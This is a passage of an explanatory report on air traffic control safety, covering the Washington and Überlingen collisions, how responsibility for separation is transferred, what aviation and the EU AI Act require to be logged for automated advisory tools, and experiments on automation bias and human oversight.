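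The jet's crew knew little of this. Helicopters and airplanes used different frequencies, so the crew could hear the controller but not the instructor's replies. The controller had meant to tell them about the helicopter, but expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. TCAS gave the crew a "traffic, traffic" warning about 20 seconds before the collision. It couldn't issue a resolution advisory because it blocks these below about 900 feet during a descent to prevent nuisance alerts near the ground. The crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. The collision killed everyone on the jet and all three people in the helicopter.

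The helicopter had no built-in traffic display or collision-avoidance system. Its crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots didn't usually watch the tablets on the low routes, and their helmets couldn't receive the tablets' audio. At impact the helicopter was at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit. Its altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the equipment's allowed tolerances, so the crew probably thought they were below the limit.

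One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. The tower's procedures normally called for separating these jobs at that hour, but allowed a supervisor to combine them. The supervisor said enough staff were on duty to separate them. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was handling 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters, and he spent 60 per cent of the last two minutes on the radio with them. Conflict alerts were common at the tower and sounded the same whether or not the danger was serious.

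### A routine approval

The NTSB's list of causes began with the FAA, which had put the helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed it properly and had not acted on warnings. The air traffic system had also come to rely too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The NTSB included the helicopter crew's failure to apply visual separation effectively among the causes.

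There is strong evidence that the tower relied on pilots' visual separation. A former operations manager said it did so "99% of the time" because of how the routes were laid out. An experienced Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes requested visual separation before seeing the traffic, when he was sure the traffic posed no threat, because he might otherwise have to hold. During a check two months before the accident, FAA evaluators heard controllers tell arriving crews that a helicopter had them in sight and was keeping clear, although the helicopter's crew had not yet said either.

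Coast Guard pilots considered the arrangement a useful way to share crowded airspace, and a manager at the tower called it "paramount" to efficiency. But this convenience made pilots less likely to be careful about accepting responsibility, because they could keep flying if they said "in sight" and might have to wait if they admitted to being unsure.

In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It also stopped using runway 33 and three other runway directions during the few helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. It had already cut the arrival rate for northward landings in good weather from 36 to 30 an hour. Removing the route was the most reliable of these changes because pilots no longer had to spot a jet crossing that part of the river at night.

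In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 further recommendations. It wanted all controllers to receive recurrent, scenario-based training in visual separation. It also asked the FAA to study a shared frequency for helicopters and airplanes when one controller handles both, develop a warning for blocked transmissions, and make conflict alerts reflect how serious a conflict is. It recommended newer collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and advisories at lower altitudes if tests showed that these were safe. In simulations of the accident, lower-altitude advisories for the jet's crew cut the risk of collision by more than 90 per cent.

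### What a valid transfer needs

People can fairly be held accountable for a duty only if it was really transferred to them. The two accidents suggest four conditions for a real transfer: someone explicitly offers the duty and someone accepts it; the new holder has the means to perform it; everyone affected knows who holds it; and the new holder can hand it back in time.

In the Washington case, the recordings include two explicit requests, each followed by an approval. But the instructor could say the required words without having found the right aircraft. A stronger acceptance of responsibility would repeat something that distinguishes the traffic, such as "regional jet turning for runway 33, in sight, passing behind". The controller could check this, as with the readback of a clearance, though it still couldn't prove that the pilot was looking at the right lights. It would also take up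 radio time, so it would be most useful where paths cross.

At Überlingen, nobody offered or accepted responsibility, and with 35 seconds left there was no time to do so. Crews and controllers have to accept the authority of resolution advisories beforehand, through rules and training that tell them what they are agreeing to. The Tupolev's crew had never clearly accepted that an advisory would override a controller, because their manuals were contradictory and they lacked simulator practice.

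Crews need the means to perform the duty they are given. The crews at Überlingen had the technical means, because the aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed their collision-avoidance advisories. The helicopter's crew at Washington did not have adequate means, because they had to pick out one light among many and keep track of it as it moved outside the view of their goggles. On a collision course, the jet would also have appeared almost stationary. A controller cannot judge all this from a pilot's voice, so the organisations that design routes and equip aircraft have to decide beforehand where visual separation is realistic.

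The Zurich controller didn't know that the Boeing was following an advisory. The Tupolev's crew knew about their own advisory but had no cockpit indication that the Boeing's crew had received the opposite one. The Boeing's crew were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller sending it down, but they had only seconds to work out what that meant. Sending advisories automatically to the controller's screen would have given him the information he lacked, provided that he was looking at it.

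At Washington, the controller and the instructor both knew that the helicopter had taken over the duty. The jet's crew was not part of the exchange, although their safety depended on it. A proper warning would have given them a reason to look for the helicopter or break off the approach. The FAA's rule already required the controller to give one, but he was too busy to do so.

ICAO's rule gave the Zurich controller a clear way to resume responsibility after an advisory, but the aircraft collided before anyone could use it. He also had no effective way to hand off work before he became overloaded, which was the harder problem that night. His colleague was out of calling distance, and the controllers in Karlsruhe who could see the danger had no authority to intervene without him. Their rules needed an exception for when a controller couldn't be reached.

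A helicopter pilot who loses sight of an airplane can tell the controller, who can then separate the two aircraft some other way. But a pilot who is watching the wrong airplane doesn't know there is a problem to report, so the controller has to be ready to take back responsibility for separation without being asked. The instruction to pass behind the jet was an attempt to do this, but the controller then approved visual separation again without hearing the instruction read back.

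A fixed deadline would help. For example, a tower could require the controller to turn or stop a helicopter if its pilot had not confirmed passing behind the jet by the time the two aircraft were two miles apart. At the final closing speed of about 200 knots, two miles would have left 36 seconds. The distance would need testing with real crews, but the controller would know when to stop asking whether the pilot could see the jet and start giving instructions.

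## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Reconstructing a decision usually takes several records, and somebody has to keep them until it becomes clear that they matter. Investigators of the Washington collision know that the controller said "pass behind" and that the helicopter's crew didn't hear it, because they had recordings from both the tower and the helicopter. They might have concluded from the tower's recording alone that the crew ignored the instruction, or from the helicopter's alone that the controller never gave it.

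### What aviation already keeps

Air navigation service providers and aircraft operators keep different records for different periods. The table gives the main minimum requirements under ICAO, EU and US rules.

| Record | What it shows | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' radio and telephone speech | What people said, agreed and read back | 30 days (ICAO, EU); 45 days (FAA) |
| Surveillance data, such as radar tracks | Where the aircraft were | 30 days (ICAO, EU) |
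| Text messages between controllers and pilots | Clearances and replies sent without speech | 30 days (ICAO, EU) |
| Paper strips, or entries in an electronic system | What the sector team wrote or typed | 30 days (ICAO, EU) |
| Sound around the controller's desk | Conversation off the radio and telephone | Last 24 hours (EU, unless the national authority decides otherwise) |
| Flight data on the aircraft | Height, speed and control movements | Last 25 hours of operation |
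| Cockpit sound | Crew conversation, warnings and switches | Last 25 hours on newer large aircraft; 2 hours on many older ones |

Providers must keep the ground records for longer if an investigation needs them. But the recorders on an aircraft overwrite their oldest data whenever the aircraft is running, so the evidence may be gone by the time an operator learns of a problem.

In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway at San Francisco. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two airplanes before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the aircraft had recorded over the crew's conversation. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

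The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which cockpit voice recorders had lost relevant sound, and has counted at least 14 more since. ICAO and EASA require 25 hours of cockpit sound on aircraft of more than 27 tonnes built since the start of 2021. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) followed, covering new airliners built since May 2025 and extending to smaller aircraft in stages. Congress has separately required airlines to refit their existing fleets by May 2030. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, so price is a weak argument against fitting one to new aircraft.

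Who may replay a recording depends on the purpose. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. An organisation that uses a system monitors its own operations, as airlines do when they analyse flight data for risky patterns. The manufacturer checks whether its product still behaves as designed. Official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents to prevent others, not to establish whether individuals were responsible. Courts and employers may want the same recordings to establish individual responsibility, so pilots and controllers care a great deal about who has access.

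### What automation adds

The traditional records show what a controller heard and said, but not what the software had calculated or which advice was on the screen when the controller gave an instruction. To establish this, investigators need a log like the one designed for the conflict tool, with the software's inputs, version and advice, and the controller's response. The log should also record when the advice appeared, which alternatives the software evaluated, the confidence level it calculated, and whether the controller later overrode the advice.

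EASA's concept paper describes what the recorded data must make possible and largely lets the manufacturer choose which fields to record. Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates. The data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down. EASA accepts that this may require extra voice recordings or even images of what people did at their desks.

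EASA also wants the system to monitor itself and record the results. The system should check whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed, whether its outputs are within the expected limits, and whether its confidence is high enough.

The manufacturer should supply the tools and documents needed to make the data readable. If only the manufacturer can decode a log, investigators have to rely on a company whose work they may be examining.

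The concept paper is guidance rather than law, and EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue in June.

### A sample log

Consider again the conflict tool and the eastbound airliner whose new level, 33,000 feet, the controller didn't enter. Suppose that the tool now uses a machine-learning model to predict how fast aircraft will climb, and that this aircraft doesn't transmit the altitude its crew has selected, so the software can't detect the mistake. The controller accepts the advice to send the westbound aircraft down. The tool's log might look like this:

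| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2, model 17 |
| Eastbound aircraft | Passing 28,000 feet, climbing at 1,000 feet a minute; cleared to 35,000, entered 14:02; selected altitude not received |
| Westbound aircraft | Level at 34,000 feet |
| Prediction | Separation lost at 14:12:00; confidence 94 per cent |
| Self-monitoring | Inputs and outputs within limits |
| Advice | Westbound aircraft to descend to 33,000 feet |
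| Display | Advice appeared at 14:06:00 with "350, entered 14:02" beside it |
| Alternative | Turn westbound aircraft 15 degrees right; ranked second, not displayed |
| Response | Accepted at 14:06:04 at the radar controller's position |
| Override | None |

From this entry, investigators could establish that the tool's advice made sense for the clearance it had, that the screen displayed the level the controller needed to check, and that the controller never had the chance to choose the turn. The self-monitoring found nothing wrong because 35,000 feet is an ordinary clearance. The 94 per cent does not show whether the clearance was right either, because it measures the model's confidence in the aircraft's path on the assumption that it was.

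The log can't show that the clearance was out of date, so investigators would need the voice recording, in which the controller tells the eastbound pilot at 14:05:41 to stop at 33,000 feet. They would also need to know that the recorder's clock agreed with the log's. If the recorder's clock were 25 seconds slow, the controller would have accepted the advice before stopping the climb. That would be a different mistake, and the tool's display would have been correct when the controller looked at it. Investigators would identify the controller from the sign-on record for the position.

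No combination of these records would prove whether the controller checked the advice. The provider allowed 40 seconds for the check when it designed the procedure, so taking only four suggests that the controller didn't do it properly. But the controller may already have been looking at these two aircraft and needed only a glance. A 40-second delay wouldn't prove that the check was done either, because the controller might have spent the time on the telephone. Images from the desk might rule out a telephone call, but they couldn't show what the controller had understood, so investigators would still have to ask the controller.

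The log is better evidence about the procedure than about any one controller. A controller could have many reasons for accepting one piece of advice after four seconds. But if controllers accepted a thousand pieces of advice and typically took four seconds over each, the provider would have good reason to think that the check its safety argument relies on was not happening. It should then change the tool or the procedure, whatever it decides about individual controllers.

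### From the version number to the test

Investigators should be able to use the version number in the log to find another set of records, kept by the manufacturer. Aviation's main software standards are DO-178C for aircraft and DO-278A for systems on the ground. Under these standards, developers of software whose failure could be dangerous should link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the code that implements them, and to the tests and their results. The links work in both directions, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find its test, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement it implements.

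For example, the conflict tool is required to withhold its advice when an aircraft's selected altitude differs from the clearance in the computer. Suppose version 4.2 displayed the advice anyway. Investigators could follow the links to see whether the developers had left the case out of the detailed requirements, coded it wrongly, or never tested it. Different people usually do these jobs, so the answer would also help show who should explain the failure.

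Machine learning weakens this chain. Developers train a model on examples instead of writing down how it should respond to each situation, and the result is a large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. EASA acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of such systems fully by breaking down requirements, as engineers do for conventional systems. It also says the model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process.

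The records for "model 17" must therefore include the data that developers selected, how they labelled it, how they trained the model and what they tested. With these records, a manufacturer can explain its choices, though it may still be unable to explain a particular output. That limit is a good reason to keep simple safety checks, such as comparing altitudes, in ordinary code outside the model, where the older standards work well.

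### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the main provision, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

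Article 19 of the Act requires a system's "provider" to keep the logs that are under its control. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. A service such as NATS would usually be the deployer. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's guide to compliance, the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months.

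These duties haven't started yet. A law passed in July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems (Cooley, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

The Act applies to aviation mainly through aviation's own rules, which under *Article 108* must take into account the requirements in one section of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 12* places the logging requirement in that section, but the duties of providers and deployers are in the next section. Aviation regulators therefore have to consider whether a system can produce logs, but the six-month minimum for keeping them doesn't automatically apply.

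Air traffic control records are usually kept for thirty days, which would be enough for most near misses but too short to discover that a model had slowly become less accurate as traffic patterns changed. EASA therefore wants organisations to be able to collect data over longer periods. For irreversible harm, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, would require companies to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This is a sensible approach, as the San Francisco recording showed.

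The same draft interprets traceability under Article 12 rather narrowly. The logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The version, inputs and output in the sample log might be enough for that. It would matter less whether the controller saw the advice and what he or she did with it. EASA's objectives suit air traffic control better because they cover both the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user.

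CEN's draft has one useful idea about those interactions, which is to count the absence of an expected change as an event. For example, if a tool sends an instruction unless the controller vetoes it within 30 seconds, the log could record that the 30 seconds passed without a veto.

### Who is listening?

Pilots objected strongly when the FAA proposed to lengthen cockpit recordings to 25 hours. Most of the 37 commenters who wrote about privacy were worried. Pilots' unions feared that recordings would leak, or that employers and prosecutors would use them. A 25-hour recording also includes earlier flights unrelated to the accident. Some commenters thought crews would censor themselves, which could be dangerous because pilots need to question each other freely.

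The FAA replied that its regulations already prohibit it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. It concluded that the benefit to investigations outweighed the concerns about recordings in its own possession. But it has no power over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, and told critics to raise that with the operators.

The FAA is right about the length of the recordings, because investigators have repeatedly lost evidence they needed. But its answer on privacy is incomplete. The pilots were worried about their employers as well as the government, and the rule only addresses the government. Pilots who want protection from their employers have to get it through company policy, a union agreement or some other law.

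The logs of an advisory tool create a similar problem for controllers, and in one respect they can be more intrusive than sound recordings. Nobody has time to listen to every conversation in a control room, but a computer can easily rank all the controllers by how quickly they accept advice. A manager might use the ranking to discipline people who seem careless. Controllers who knew this could wait a few seconds before clicking. They would then appear in the log to be checking more carefully, and the provider would lose its best evidence that the procedure wasn't working.

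Providers can reduce this risk by removing names before they analyse trends. CEN's draft describes this de-identification as altering data so that nobody can identify the people concerned, directly or indirectly. That is difficult in a small control room, where the time and sector may be enough to show who was on duty. The provider could group the results by month and keep the detailed entries separately, for use only after a reportable event. ISO/IEC's draft logging standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has separate rules on access to logs for users, providers and third parties. A provider should also record who opens the detailed entries, so that controllers can find out if a manager has looked at them.

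People also need to know that nobody has altered the log, particularly when the organisation holding it may be to blame. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-evident logs among the ways to verify human oversight. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to attach to each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody later changes an acceptance into a rejection, the codes no longer match. This method can detect later changes to an entry, but not errors that were in it from the start.

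### Better evidence than a click

If a click reveals too little about the controller's judgement, designers can require a more informative response. For example, the software could require the controller to type the eastbound pilot's last read-back level before accepting the advice. Typing 330 would show that the controller had recalled the right clearance, and the software could immediately detect that it differed from 350. This would be much better evidence than a click, and it might also prevent the accident.

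It would also give controllers more to type, and they already fall behind on typing when they're busy. The provider could limit the extra step to aircraft that don't transmit their selected altitude. Requiring it every time would probably make the step routine, and controllers might start copying the number from the screen.

The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging also adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. It says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The provider of the conflict tool might discover only after several months that it needed to know which other alerts were on the screen. It should therefore review what the tool logs before the tool enters service, and again after incidents and software changes.

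### Explanations produced afterwards

Investigators will also want to know why the tool gave its advice. If the tool uses a complex model, the manufacturer may offer an explanation generated after the event. EASA mentions several techniques for producing one, including local approximation and saliency maps. Local approximation replaces the complex model with a simpler one that gives similar answers in similar situations. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as an image, that seem to have influenced the output most.

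Such an explanation can be plausible but wrong about the cause. Suppose the level in an aircraft's flight plan nearly always matches the level in its latest clearance. The complex model may use the flight plan, while the simpler one gives the same answers using the clearance. An investigator who trusted the simpler model would blame the missing entry, and the manufacturer would leave a serious fault in its product.

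A safer method is to run the original model again. Investigators give model 17 the inputs from the log and confirm that it produces the same advice. Then they change only the eastbound aircraft's clearance, from 35,000 to 33,000 feet. If the advice disappears, it depended on the outdated entry. If the tool still advises the westbound aircraft to descend, something else is wrong, and entering the clearance on time wouldn't have prevented the bad advice.

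If the tool showed the controller an explanation at the time of the decision, the log should include its exact wording, because even an inaccurate explanation may have persuaded the controller to accept the advice. Explanations generated later should carry the date and the name of the method that generated them, so that nobody mistakes them for something the controller saw.

Rerunning the model can reconstruct a decision only if the log contains every input that affected the result, including any earlier data the model was still using. The manufacturer also has to keep the old model and the software needed to run it. Companies routinely replace old versions, so the provider's contract should require the manufacturer to keep both for at least as long as the logs.

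## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors, and does being answerable help?

In the sample log, a controller accepted bad advice after four seconds. The provider had counted on that controller to compare the tool's clearance with the pilot's last readback, and many safety arguments for automation depend on a person in the same way. Experiments with students, pilots and controllers give little support for this reliance, because people miss many of a machine's errors, including some they would have caught without it. Making people answerable for their decisions led them to miss fewer errors in some experiments but had no clear effect in others.

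### The work left over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it goes wrong.

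Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may control the plant like a beginner, and then can't tell whether it is responding strangely because of a fault or because of clumsy handling. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so an out-of-practice operator needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Air traffic controllers at Athis Mons took over within about a minute, but they had flight strips to read and a colleague standing by. A controller who suddenly gets several flights back from a computer may not have either kind of help.

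Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. According to Bainbridge, making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

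Her most serious objection is that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more accurately, nobody can verify those decisions as it makes them. A person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A controller can't recalculate the paths of 20 aircraft, but can notice that the tool is sending one of them to a level that another already occupies. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

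The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, but heavy traffic creates a different problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A controller may therefore miss the tool's mistakes on a busy afternoon as well as on a slow night.

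### Controllers with an imperfect aid

The best-known test with air traffic controllers comes from *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005). The paper reports two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of free flight, which makes aircraft's paths harder for controllers to predict. An aid warned them of conflicts between aircraft.

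In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid made mistakes, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

That comparison rests on a single conflict, so it can't show how often controllers would miss such conflicts at work. But showing each controller many failures would have created another problem. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. They would then watch it more closely than they would a tool that almost always works.

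The same pattern has turned up often enough to be nicknamed the lumberjack effect. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, since taller trees do more damage when they fall. People cope worse with an aid's errors the more it does for them when it is right. For a provider, good results in normal operation are therefore no evidence that controllers will manage a failure, and may even be a warning that they won't.

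Controllers can also miss conflicts when the aid works properly. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) examine why aircraft came too close together over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict-detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the possible conflicts the tool presents leaves controllers less time to search the radar for others. The incidents can't show how many conflicts the tool helped controllers prevent, so they don't justify removing it, but they are evidence against the idea that controllers search the radar just as they would without it.

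Newer experiments examine what happens when automation hands work back to people. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) reports a University of Western Australia experiment in which 204 students took part in an air traffic control simulation, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. The comparison matters to any provider choosing between levels of automation. But students have no long-practised skill to lose, so their results can't show whether Bainbridge's main point holds for controllers.

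*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a more realistic sector, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time. People worked for eight minutes with extra tools, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds, then eight minutes with equipment like today's, and finally eight minutes with the extra tools back but malfunctioning. Because the malfunctions came last, tiredness could partly explain any drop in performance. Neither experiment directly repeats Metzger and Parasuraman's, so that result still needs to be replicated with working controllers and current tools.

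### Missing prompts and wrong ones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested both questions in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

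Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about another six.

| Average result per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Misses among the six events it failed to announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | No aid to follow | 3.92 |
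| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed about 41 per cent. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

These students didn't think the aid was infallible. They estimated that it announced events about 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still failed to check it. This suggests that training needs to do more than tell people a tool can be wrong, since these students already knew that.

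The aid still improved the students' overall score by about five events. They gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious. But if a mistake where the aid was wrong does more than about twice as much harm as one where it was right, the students would have been better off without the aid. A provider has to make the same calculation for a conflict tool, because an average score doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does.

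The students had only ten minutes' practice, but professionals also miss automation errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits in a flight simulation (*Automation Bias*, 1998). The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures that affected the flight, such as a new altitude that hadn't loaded correctly. Every pilot who received a false engine fire warning shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments didn't support the warning. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in beginners and experts.

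### Does it help to be answerable?

One remedy for too little checking is to tell people they will have to justify what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again using a simulated flying task, and varied what participants would have to answer for. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors.

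The wording of the duty therefore affects how controllers treat advice. A controller who must answer for delays has a reason to accept it quickly, whereas having to answer for accuracy is a reason to check the clearance first. Managers in most control rooms want both, but if they mention delays every week and accuracy once a year, controllers in effect answer for delays.

In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers reanalyzed the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had reported a similar link between feeling accountable and avoiding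 automation bias in two groups of participants.

Imposed accountability is a weak version of Bovens's mechanism, with the experimenter as the forum. Felt accountability is closer to what he called a virtue. The pilots' results don't show that the first produces the second. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and possibly a court, so an interview with a psychologist may add very little. With only 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful people who would have checked their instruments anyway, so an airline that urged its other pilots to feel more accountable might get no improvement.

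Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested accountability without an experimenter watching. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their own and the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in their combined score, their workload or how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins called the results inconclusive, which is fair because only three of the 11 measures differed. The results are almost the reverse of the pilots' results, since expecting an interview changed people's behaviour without making them feel more accountable.

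People can make fewer commission errors by getting better at recognising bad advice or by rejecting more advice of every kind, and none of these experiments separates the two. This limitation matters more in a control room than in a laboratory, because each unnecessary rejection means working out another solution, usually while other pilots are calling. Suppose that one piece of advice in 200 is wrong, and that a careful controller rejects 90 per cent of the bad advice and 5 per cent of the good. In 1,000 pieces of advice, the controller will catch four or five of the five bad ones and reject about 50 good ones. If fear of an inquiry raises those rates to 98 and 15 per cent, the controller will catch an average of only 0.4 more bad ones and reject about 100 more good ones. A trial of accountability should therefore count the good advice that people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

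The example also helps explain why conscientious people stop checking. More than nine out of ten of this controller's rejections were mistakes, even before the inquiry made the controller suspicious. A controller who learns this from experience will reasonably conclude that the tool is usually right when the two differ.

### The process or the outcome?

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability. They found that it makes people think harder only when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to spend their effort defending the decision.

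The audience should also be interested in how people decided, not only in how things turned out. Under outcome accountability, a supervisor would ask the controller whether the two aircraft stayed apart. Under process accountability, the supervisor would ask, even if nothing had gone wrong, what the controller compared before accepting the advice.

Whether controllers are judged on outcomes or on process matters especially when the tool is reliable. If one piece of advice in 1,000 is wrong, a controller who never checks will have no error to explain the other 999 times. Judging outcomes would teach that controller that checking is a waste of time, while judging the process could reveal the missing check before anyone was harmed.

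Aviation partly meets Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Controllers know in advance that the recorders are running, but they usually know what their supervisors think, and most inquiries start because of a bad outcome. A provider could get closer to process accountability by regularly asking controllers to talk through a few ordinary pieces of advice they accepted. The conversation would have to happen the same day, because a controller who had handled a hundred more flights would mostly be guessing.

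Lerner and Tetlock drew on studies of how people make judgements and explain them to others. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the one from 2000 and another from 2017. Wilkins had missed the pilots' study, but even with it the evidence was thin, and little of it bears on AI advice. A researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, gives one reason to expect the problem to be worse with AI advice. In the researcher's own studies, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. This supports checking how people make decisions from a tool's first week in service, before the habit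 forms. The studies didn't test whether process accountability would prevent the habit, but an experiment with controllers and AI advice could settle that fairly cheaply.

### Sharing oversight across an organisation

The overseer discussed so far has been one person at a desk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that divides the job among more people. It grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

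Gaube and colleagues' framework has two layers. The task layer consists of the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and rules for monitoring the task layer and intervening to reduce the risks. A controller can be part of both layers by using a tool and also overseeing it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

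One framework divides oversight into three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and may lead to retraining the model or redesigning the work. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each kind, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and, if necessary, intervene. To monitor well, they need to get the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take.

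Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for air traffic control. The table condenses their answers.

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Alerts and advice, compared with radar and flight strips | Accept, change or reject advice; turn off a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Error patterns, incident reports, accepted and rejected advice | Retrain the model; change the software or procedures |
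| Compliance | Compliance officers, auditors | Audits, incident reports, gaps in the evidence | Demand evidence; order corrections; suspend a system |

With the conflict tool, the controller sees one piece of advice at a time, but a safety engineer who studies the logs can see that controllers habitually accept advice too quickly to have checked it. A compliance officer can ask whether the safety argument still holds and suspend the tool if it doesn't. They could have withdrawn the tool months before the descent in the example, though neither could have stopped the descent itself.

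The template also helps people find gaps. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. For air traffic control, they list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk.

However, they define oversight too broadly, treating each decision to accept or override the AI's advice as an act of oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, take a stricter view, although the two papers share several authors. If a process can't continue without a person's approval, they regard the approval as part of the process, so someone who gives it as a matter of routine provides no oversight. This is the better way to classify a four-second click, since otherwise a provider could report perfect oversight because its controllers had clicked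 on everything.

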